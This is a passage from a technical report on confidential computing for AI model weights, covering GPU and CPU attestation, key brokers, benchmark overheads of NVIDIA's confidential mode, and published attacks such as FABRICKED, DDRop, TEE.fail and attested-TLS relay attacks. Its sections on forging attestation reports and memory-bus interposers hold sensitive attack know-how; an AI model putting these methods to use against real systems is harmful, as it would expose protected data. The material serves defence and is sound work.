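Once the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. It should send a nonce (a random number used once) for the GPU to include in the report, so that the host can't replay an old one. On the H100, the report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block contains the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's basic firmware).

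The verifier uses the version numbers to download two signed files from NVIDIA, called reference integrity manifests, which list the permitted hashes for that driver and that VBIOS. It checks the manifests' own certificates and signatures, then compares the recorded hashes with the lists. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

This comparison shows that the firmware is a true copy of the version it claims to be. An outdated version also matches its own manifest, so the owner must set a minimum version too, unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest.

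### An example: eight rented GPUs

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server with eight Blackwell GPUs and an AMD CPU. It encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key in a key broker, a program on its own premises that releases keys according to a written policy. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this arrangement for containers (packaged applications), each running inside a small confidential virtual machine (CVM).

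When the application starts, an agent in the CVM requests the key from the broker. The broker replies with a nonce. The agent collects a report from the CPU and one from each GPU, and sends them to a verification service.

| What is checked | Who checks it | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware at startup | The GPU | NVIDIA's signatures |
| CPU identity, firmware version and debug setting | Verification service | AMD's certificates and the company's policy |
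| The CVM's software image | Verification service | A hash the company recorded when it built the image |
| Certificates of all eight GPUs | Verification service | NVIDIA's root certificate and revocation records |
| Measurement records of all eight GPUs | Verification service | NVIDIA's manifests |
| The combined result and the nonce | Key broker | The company's policy |

If Blackwell reports contain as many records as the H100's, the service has 512 GPU measurements to compare. If they all pass, the broker encrypts the model key so that only this CVM can read it. The CVM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs through the encrypted transfers described in the previous section.

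Suppose one record from the eighth GPU doesn't match. The verifier finds that the GPU is not in the expected state, and the broker keeps the key. The provider still has only ciphertext, so the delay doesn't expose the company's model. The mismatch alone doesn't reveal the cause, which could be tampering, a failed firmware update or a missing manifest entry.

The company shouldn't release the key while the faulty GPU is still attached, even if the other seven pass, because a model split across all eight would have part of its weights on the faulty one. The company can ask for another server, or have the provider repair or remove the GPU and then repeat the whole check.

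### Whose verification service to trust

NVIDIA runs a Remote Attestation Service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together. An owner who uses it depends on the service staying online and secure, since an intruder who controlled it could approve any machine. But the owner has to trust NVIDIA to be honest even without the service, because NVIDIA makes the chips, holds the root key and publishes the manifests.

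A verifier can also run inside the CVM, as in the setup that Gu and colleagues examined. A remote owner can rely on its verdict only if the CPU's report proves that the CVM contains an unmodified verifier. Otherwise, the host could install one that approves everything. A verification service run by the cloud provider is the weakest choice for an owner who wants protection from that provider.

Owners with strict requirements can run the verifier themselves, but they still need NVIDIA's manifests and revocation records. If they use an isolated network of the kind RAND recommends for SL5, they would have to import copies and might learn of a revocation late.

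NVIDIA's manifests also don't cover the owner's software, so the owner must record the right hashes for the operating system, boot settings and application. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that a modified service can keep the name of the original, so the verifier must check the measurements that belong to that name. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems, a German maker of confidential-computing software, disclosed a critical flaw of this kind in its product Contrast, which generated policies that didn't detect every substituted software image.

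According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes its reference values by entering every production build of its Private Cloud Compute in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Outsiders can then see if Apple deploys a different build, which they couldn't do with a private list of hashes.

### How often to attest again

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to later requests. But Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that continuous attestation is generally necessary. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

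A check at startup makes sense for firmware that can't change without a reset. A reset also wipes the GPU's memory, so the owner has to supply the weights again and can attest the GPU first. Long-running services need further checks, because a patch or a revocation may arrive months after startup.

A new attestation report detects only changes in what the hardware measures. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running program, the hashes taken at startup stay the same. Failing a check also doesn't remove a key the machine already has, although the broker can refuse to issue new ones. A sensible policy is to attest at every start and reset, after every security update, and before issuing each new key.

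### How to bind the CPU's report to the GPU's

Eight valid GPU reports and one valid CPU report don't prove that the nine chips are in the same server. An attacker could combine the CPU report from one server with GPU reports from another. Putting the same nonce in all nine reports shows only that they are recent.

Software in the CVM can put any data in one field of the CPU report, including a hash of the nonce, the GPU reports and a public key it has just created. The CPU signs this field along with the measurement of the CVM's software, so the owner knows that the measured software collected those GPU reports. If the owner has checked that the software accepts reports only from GPUs with which it has an encrypted session, the nine reports belong together. The broker then encrypts the model key with the new public key.

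This makes the whole result depend on the CPU. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the GPU reports don't protect the model key, because the CVM that receives it could be running any software.

### Fabricked: forging reports on AMD servers

Researchers at ETH Zurich found a way to do this on AMD servers without physical access (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026). Their paper, *FABRICKED*, assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI boot firmware, as a cloud operator does. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand such an attacker.

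AMD's server CPUs consist of several small chips joined by an interconnect, the Infinity Fabric. Registers in this interconnect determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device, such as a USB controller. The boot firmware sets the device routes because they vary by motherboard. It should then have the CPU's security processor lock the registers.

The attack combines two faults. The security processor didn't verify that the lock was on, so malicious boot firmware could skip requesting it. The interconnect also applied device routes to the security processor's requests before considering memory routes. An attacker could therefore mark part of main memory as belonging to a device, and anything the security processor wrote there would disappear.

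The researchers used this against the table that prevents the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's protected memory. The security processor normally fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. Its writes were lost, but SEV-SNP still started as usual, and the table kept whatever the attacker had put there. The attacker could then write to pages that the table should have protected.

One of these pages holds the measurement of a CVM's software, encrypted with a key that stays the same until the host restarts. The attacker starts a CVM from the genuine image, copies the encrypted measurement, then starts a malicious image and pastes the copy over its measurement. The security processor signs a report with the genuine measurement, and every certificate check succeeds because the signature is real. The forgery worked every time. It replays old encrypted data, which memory engines use version numbers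 and trees to prevent.

Another version of the attack leaves the genuine software in place and switches on debug mode after attestation, which lets the hypervisor read and write the CVM's memory. The debug setting is encrypted too, so the attacker changes its ciphertext at random, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time. In 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the CVM could not detect the failed attempts. A later attestation report would include the debug setting, but an attacker could probably restore the original ciphertext first.

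### Affected processors and AMD's fix

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. They reported the problem to AMD in August 2025. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), came out that April. It describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for two older generations, so owners should treat those as affected too.

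| Server processors | Fix released | Minimum SNP firmware value in the report |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit = 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

Because a model owner can't install the fix and a malicious host has no reason to, the owner's broker should refuse any CPU whose report shows a value below the minimum. The host can't get round this check by running old firmware that reports a newer version, because the CPU derives its signing key partly from the firmware version, as Sardar and colleagues explain.

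AMD attributes the flaw to the missing check on the lock and doesn't mention the order of the routes. Schlüter and colleagues say the attack becomes infeasible if the security processor enforces the lock and then rebuilds its map of memory. They couldn't tell whether correcting the order would require a new generation of CPUs.

Intel's TDX also treats the boot firmware as untrusted, but the researchers couldn't test it because Intel doesn't document its checks. They cite a Google security review that found no weakness against malicious boot firmware. That is mildly reassuring, though the reviewers complained that they lacked specifications and source code.

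The minimum version will keep rising as researchers find new attacks. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), from the same research group, describes another attack through the interconnect, which makes the security processor write values the attacker chooses. AMD released fixes in August for two later attacks, Mior and Skyfall, but doesn't plan to give server makers the matching platform firmware until November and December, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

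### Diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

An accurate attestation report doesn't protect the model key if the key goes to the wrong machine. A key broker normally communicates over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In the TLS handshake, the client and server exchange public values, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides derive keys for the data that follows. Attested TLS adds the server's attestation report to this exchange.

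Researchers have found two ways to misdirect such a connection. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines an Intel design and an IETF draft that replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client then learns that it has reached a genuine machine with the right software, but not whose machine it is. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a different genuine machine, possibly in the attacker's own laboratory.

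In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and the intended machine and presents that machine's report as its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet studied this attack in a companion paper accepted for ESORICS 2026, a security conference. They modelled seven ways to bind a report to a connection by including something from the handshake in the report. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, they found that none of the seven prevented relaying. Four used a single item: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a secret value that TLS derives early on, or the server's public key. The other three used combinations.

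SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) introduces the research as a finding about diversion, then states that none of the seven bindings prevented relaying. These are separate attacks, and the seven-binding proof assumes that designers have already fixed diversion. Relaying is hard to prevent because the keys that protect application data depend on the whole handshake, including the report, so a report sent during the handshake can't contain a value derived from those keys.

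The relay attack is also hard to carry out. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* explains that the attacker must obtain the temporary private key that the genuine machine uses in the handshake. An attacker who could read that key from the CVM's memory might as well take the weights directly. But Sardar and colleagues list ways the key can leak without such access, including poor random numbers and virtual machines cloned with their random-number generator's state. They point to a fault that could make Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it has broken any attested TLS product.

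The table shows the affected products and projects as of September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues.

| Product or project | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Advisory in March, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10; two more in August, both 9.1 |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Advisory in July; still vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable |
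| Privasys | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation | Archived in July |

One of the August advisories for Cocos AI describes a simpler mistake. On AMD machines, Cocos AI's verifier could accept a report whose binding field was empty or missing, so no choice of binding would have helped.

Severity scores are poor evidence for Sardar and colleagues' claim that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They base the claim on its main flaw scoring 7.5, higher than Fabricked's 5.9. But Fabricked scores lower partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges, and confidential computing is meant to stop attackers who have them.

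### The standards body's response and the proposed repairs

The IETF moved the work on attested TLS to a new working group called SEAT. In an April 2026 talk, Sardar (2026) described SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. The main vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. Four of them co-wrote a replacement that changes the binding and adds another attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say the new binding still allows relaying and that attestation after the handshake would be enough by itself. Neither the replacement nor their own draft has official standing in the IETF.

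Attestation can be done after the handshake because both ends of the connection then share secret keys, and the attestation report can be bound to those keys. An owner who wants to attest only once can do so right after connecting, before sending the model key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different repair, TLSLatch, that doesn't require changing the application. It puts a hash of the server's temporary Diffie-Hellman public value in the report. The client hashes the value from its own connection and rejects the report if the two hashes differ. An attacker can copy the public value but can't derive the session keys without the matching private number. Sardar and colleagues maintain that a binding must include a shared secret. TLSLatch uses only public data, so it should go through the same formal analysis before anyone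 relies on it.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in that view, but the evidence supports it because none of the seven proofs involves a forged report.

### What a valid report does not prove

A valid report doesn't show that the software is harmless, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal whether it has bugs or sends customers' prompts elsewhere. NVIDIA says its container design doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application. The owner has to inspect the software before recording its hash, and a customer who can't inspect it has to rely on someone who has.

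A valid report doesn't show where the machine is. Each GPU has a unique identity certificate, so a model's owner could accept only chips on a list, but would need a reliable record of which chips are in which building. Participants in the SEAT group have raised the same question about CPU identifiers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, so that a client can reject one in an attacker's laboratory. This helps only if the client trusts that organisation to guard its hardware, so it doesn't help a model's owner who wants protection from the provider's staff.

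A valid attestation report also does not prove that the machine's keys are still secret. According to CyberInsider, the researchers behind TEE.fail, a physical attack on server memory, extracted an Intel machine's attestation key and could then sign valid reports for a confidential virtual machine that had no hardware protection. A revocation check catches such a report only after the manufacturer has learned of the theft and revoked the key's certificate.

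## Measuring what the encryption costs

Published figures for how much output a server loses in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode range from nothing to more than half. The GPU itself barely slows down, because it computes on plaintext. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300, a later Blackwell GPU than the B200, multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The loss comes from moving data and commands over encrypted links, so it depends on how often the software moves them.

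### Paired runs on one machine

A fair test runs the same job twice on one machine and changes only the confidential setting. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a June 2026 study, used this method on a server with eight B200s, keeping the GPUs, disks and copy of the model the same. For the confidential run, the researchers switched on the GPUs' confidential mode and ran the virtual machine inside Intel's TDX, so their figures include the overhead of protecting the CPU's memory.

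Earlier programs can leave a confidential GPU in a stale state, in which it works slowly despite showing 100 per cent utilisation. In one early run, this made a job's overhead appear to be 16 per cent when it was actually 2 per cent. Restarting the machine before each measurement prevents the problem. The usual timing tools are also unreliable, because confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers and disables profiling. The researchers instead used a global clock on the GPU or measured total output over time.

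Single runs give noisy estimates of the encryption overhead. For one workload on eight GPUs, two single passes gave overheads of 4.8 and 1.1 per cent, while two sessions with five runs in each mode gave 3.6 and 2.8 per cent.

The ordinary run should also use its own best settings. Yin and Wang turned off a scheduling feature in both modes and found a loss of about 1 per cent. But that feature speeds up an ordinary server, and the confidential server produced 9 per cent less than an ordinary server that used it.

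*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a throughput gap of 17.7 per cent for a small model. Output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second in confidential mode, a loss of 15 per cent. The reported percentage overstates the loss because it is the difference divided by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput.

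### Results for the B200

The main test in the B200 study ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 229 billion weights for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output.

| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
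| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Four GPUs delivered 94 per cent of the output of eight, so there is little reason to spread this model across more than four. The low overhead figures depend on long answers. When the researchers cut the answers to 256 tokens, the overhead on eight GPUs rose to 14.4 per cent.

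The authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. They also publish high figures, but their summary of training overhead omits the 8-bit result.

### How other measurements compare

NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98 per cent of normal with encryption on. Its own tests on a B300 server, with patched software, show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. NVIDIA ran the unencrypted baseline without an option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs, so the measured losses might have been larger if the baseline had used it.

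*Confidential LLM Inference*, an academic study from ETH Zurich with some support from Intel, found performance losses of 4 to 8 per cent on one H100. The researchers rented a different type of Azure machine for each mode, so the test was not paired. The result supports a single-digit percentage loss for a small model on one older GPU, but it can't confirm the results for several Blackwell GPUs working together.

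Verma and Drean (2026), who work at the confidential inference service Tinfoil, report higher figures in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Using unmodified vLLM, a widely used serving program, they found that confidential computing more than doubled the delay between tokens when eight B300s handled a single request. Yin and Wang measured a slowdown of up to 2.42 times on one B300 running GLM-4.7-Flash, which they had set up to guess several tokens ahead and then check them. Verma and Drean explain that this method needs extra trips between host and GPU.

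| Source | GPUs | Measured cost of serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| B200 study | 1 to 8 B200s | Under 1% to 48% of output |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% of output |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | 1 H100 | 4 to 8% of output |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 10 to 17% of output, recalculated as a loss |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | From 1% of output to a slowdown of 2.42 times |
| Verma and Drean | 1 to 8 B300s or H200s | About 1% to over 100% more delay per token |

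An owner whose software is patched and whose model writes long answers can reasonably plan for a single-digit percentage loss in performance. Anyone using a standard installation should expect a larger loss until they have tested it.

### The charge for each command

A GPU waits for the host to send it commands, such as an order to multiply two matrices. The B200 study measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, where commands travel over an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds don't depend on the size of the job, so they matter less when each command starts more work. With eight GPUs grouped together, a command took about 31 microseconds.

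The researchers wrote a small program to show how this overhead adds up during decoding, when a model produces its answer one token at a time. Each step handled eight requests and needed 181 commands: five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, and one more for the output.

| How the host sends the step | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 times |
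| One recorded graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 times |

At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands add 2.2 milliseconds, but the step grew by 3.7. The researchers don't explain the other 1.5 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds a minimum, and the most likely explanation is a longer delay per command. The delay would have to be 20.5 microseconds to account for the whole increase. Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds per command on a B300 in ordinary mode and 26 in confidential mode. That difference of 18.6 microseconds would add 3.4 milliseconds over 181 commands. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the GPU never computes while the host is sending.

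A CUDA graph avoids most of the encryption overhead, as the second row of the table shows. The graph is a recording of a fixed sequence of commands that the host can start with a single launch. The overhead therefore applies to one launch instead of 181 commands, and the step takes only 0.09 milliseconds longer. According to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026), the time to launch a graph in CUDA 13.0 hardly depends on how many commands it contains, whereas in CUDA 11.8 it grew with every command.

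Real serving software often can't record the whole step. vLLM, for example, breaks the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the B200 study, confidential mode cut vLLM's output with a 9-billion-weight model by 48 per cent when graphs were off. With graphs on, output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, which added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. The researchers divided this by 12 microseconds to get about 185 commands and said their small program had predicted the loss exactly. That claim is too strong, because 12 microseconds per command left 40 per cent of the added time unexplained in the small program itself.

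Yin and Wang instead traced nearly all the lost time in vLLM on a B300 to 1,138 small copies from host to GPU, which each took 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 32. In their tests, sending commands one by one slowed confidential and normal modes equally. But Verma and Drean found that turning off CUDA graphs in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the confidential overhead, which supports the view that sending commands causes the slowdown. The relative effect of copies and commands may differ between software versions, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Either way, the remedy is to communicate between the host and GPU less often.

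### Why unpatched software loses a third

After each decoding step, the host copies the new tokens back from the GPU. An ordinary server does this in the background while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, and the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. In the B200 study, this delay cut an 8-billion-parameter model's output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second with 64 requests at a time. GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent.

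NVIDIA's patches for SGLang, another serving program, move the copy to a separate thread so the scheduler can keep running. In tests of a larger model on one GPU, the patched software lost less than 1 per cent as the number of requests varied, but it lost 6.5 per cent with the worst combination of input and output lengths. On unpatched vLLM, Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost output with a setting that turns off background scheduling.

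### The charge for traffic between GPUs

In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs then combine their results in an exchange called an all-reduce. On four B200s, NVLink encryption cut the speed of this exchange from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. That is a 16 per cent drop, although the paper reports 10 per cent. The overhead applies to every byte, so handling more requests at once doesn't make it proportionally smaller. Encryption slows small transfers more, raising the delay for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

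Encryption may not cause all of the delay. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, but also one of 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware is a cause. Blackwell also loses a shortcut in confidential mode, because its NVLink switches can normally add the GPUs' results together but can't do this when they handle only ciphertext.

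Encryption adds proportionally more overhead to short answers because the model must first read the whole prompt, which requires large exchanges between GPUs. A long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The overhead also depends on how the owner splits the model across GPUs. In one B200 test, two GPUs shared each attention layer, and the overhead rose from 9.0 to 14.5 per cent as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, whose attention layers were kept whole on each GPU, the overhead fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent.

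Encryption slowed training more than serving in the B200 study because training requires frequent exchanges of data. Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models. On eight B300s, Llama 3.3 70B lost 21 per cent of its training speed when they updated all the weights, and 30 per cent with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computing per step but needs much of the same coordination.

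Older results were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reported that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. Each exchange broke into smaller ones that the GPUs had to encrypt and decrypt separately. Grouping the exchanges into larger packets reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

### Loading a model

Suppose a company splits 400 gigabytes of weights evenly across eight GPUs, so each receives 50 gigabytes. If all eight load at once at the B200 study's rate of about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, loading takes about 5 seconds. At the ordinary rate of 51.6 gigabytes a second, it would take about 1 second.

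The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, so adding threads doesn't help. The researchers didn't test eight loads at once. Another of their measurements was only 3.5 gigabytes a second, and at that rate the example would take 14 seconds.

Loading software can waste far more time than this. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model onto a confidential B300, while a loader that prepared eight parallel copying channels in advance took 8.4 seconds. Both runs were confidential, so the difference shows how badly the default loader suited confidential mode rather than how much time encryption adds.

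A few extra seconds at startup hardly affect a service that runs for weeks, but they add up if one GPU keeps switching between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested this with three small models on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode lost 31 to 41 per cent. With a 40-second limit, the confidential server completed about half of its requests in time and the ordinary one about 70 per cent.

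### Costs that remain unmeasured

All the Blackwell tests above used Intel hosts, so the overhead with AMD's confidential virtual machines is unknown. Wang and colleagues report only averages and medians, which can hide long delays for the slowest requests.

A larger gap is that the B200 study left out traffic between servers. In confidential mode, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites earlier work that put the speed of this route at 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. The training figures above apply to a single server, and a run across hundreds of servers could slow down much more.

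The B200 study also left out the time needed to start a confidential virtual machine and attest it, and NVIDIA's published tests don't include it either. An operator who adds servers to meet sudden demand would need to measure that delay, because a new server can't load the model until it receives the key.

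## Defending against physical access and side channels

Intel and AMD offer confidential computing as protection from whoever runs the server. But their threat models exclude an attacker who opens the server and puts a device on the memory bus, the wires between the CPU and its memory modules. NVIDIA wants to prevent such a device from revealing data in host memory, but only the CPU can encrypt that memory, so NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD for protection they don't promise.

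Insiders and state services may well have physical access. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could also plant a device during delivery, and that a government could compel an operator to open its machines. Some side-channel attacks don't require touching the machine.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that place an interposer between a server's CPU and one of its memory modules. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one changes it.

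| Attack | Memory | Interposer | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | The key that signs an Intel SGX server's attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | Under 50 euros | Plaintext from SGX memory; a break in AMD SEV's attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
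| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | Control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX; forged TDX reports |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they could build its interposer from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the CPU doesn't guard. An earlier attack, BadRAM, used the same idea, and manufacturers responded with firmware defences. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk abstract, explains that Battering RAM defeats those defences by creating the overlap while the server is running.

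Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4. However, the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5 within weeks, and Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team expected a more advanced interposer to work on DDR5 too. DDR5's new command format blocks the trick with addresses, but DDRop gets round this by making a memory module discard data the CPU has told it to write.

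The price of these attacks has fallen sharply. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that a tap could follow which addresses a protected program used. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such a setup, but they built their own for less than $1,000. DDRop's $159 covers parts bought in batches of ten and excludes labour and development. Its designers have released the plans.

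The attacker needs little time inside the building. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop takes minutes to install and then runs entirely in software. Both attacks also require control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, so a technician would need an administrator's help or privileges. A cloud operator, or a state that has taken over its systems, would have both physical and administrative access.

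### Repeated ciphertexts and stale data

Confidential servers encrypt host memory with a form of AES that takes the address into account but has no version number:

*ciphertext = AES(key, address, data)*

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. This is called deterministic encryption. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in one block of memory, an observer will see only two ciphertexts there and needs to learn just once which one means yes. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary of this kind, mapping ciphertext to plaintext, for data with few possible values.

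The method works on keys because a program that signs a report looks up entries in a small table, and a secret number determines which entries it uses. Chuang and colleagues recognised the entries by their repeated ciphertexts and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. The method wouldn't work well on model weights, because one 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and can take far too many values.

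AMD's Zen 5 servers have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the bus can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used this gap to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Active attacks exploit the lack of freshness. When DDRop makes the memory module drop a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the CPU treats it as current. *FABRICKED* also exploited lost writes, on AMD servers and without a physical device.

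*TEE Anchor* correctly names deterministic encryption as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM in today's designs, but fixing it would not be enough. Adding a new random number to each write would hide repetitions from a passive tap, but an active interposer could still leave old data in place. Stopping DDRop requires a freshness check anchored inside the CPU, such as an integrity tree.

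Intel dropped these protections when it moved confidential computing from personal computers to servers. The older version of SGX used a different input for every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while server CPUs now encrypt up to a terabyte.

### From a memory tap to a false GPU report

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from a GPU. The CPU's report should have exposed this, because its signature binds the GPU reports to one machine. But the researchers had Intel's signing key for a real CPU with fully up-to-date status, so they could sign any CPU report. They tested this on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, including a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without hardware protection.

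A key broker that relied on such reports would release the model key to an unprotected machine. The attacker could then copy the weights without breaking NVIDIA's encryption or touching HBM.

DDRop could lead to the same loss. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a malicious virtual machine on an Intel TDX server and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The CPU then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch it into debug mode had a 50 per cent chance of success.

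Intel offers a stronger setting for TDX, called cryptographic integrity. It prevents the attack on another customer's virtual machine but not the false measurement, because there the attacker changes data in their own machine. Model owners should still ask for the setting, but the false measurement is the more serious problem for key release, since the broker would send the key straight to the attacker. DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD servers, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

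The older attacks affect GPUs less directly. WireTap broke SGX but not the virtual-machine protection that NVIDIA's mode requires. Battering RAM did break attestation in AMD's SEV, so an owner has no good reason to trust an attestation report from a DDR4 AMD server that a stranger could have opened.

Much of this exposure comes from making the GPU depend on the CPU. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for defending models against states, notes that Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and check code. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the owner doesn't have to trust the CPU. With such a design, someone tapping host memory should see only data that the owner had encrypted for the accelerator. The design would not stop someone from probing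 the accelerator itself.

### The makers' replies and the remaining options

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine in existing CPUs by updating their microcode, the processor's low-level code. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

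Their position is consistent, since they expect the data centre's operator to provide physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. For them, a valid report is reasonable evidence that a remote administrator hasn't tampered with the server, but weak evidence that someone who has opened it hasn't.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check where a machine is, or accept only a list of CPUs known to be in secure buildings. A list is the stricter defence because it forces an attacker to reach one of the listed CPUs. Otherwise, the attacker could buy any suitable server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. A company that doesn't trust its cloud provider's staff would still have to use its own building or have its own guards watch the servers.

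None of these attacks works directly on HBM, which has no socket into which someone could slip an interposer.

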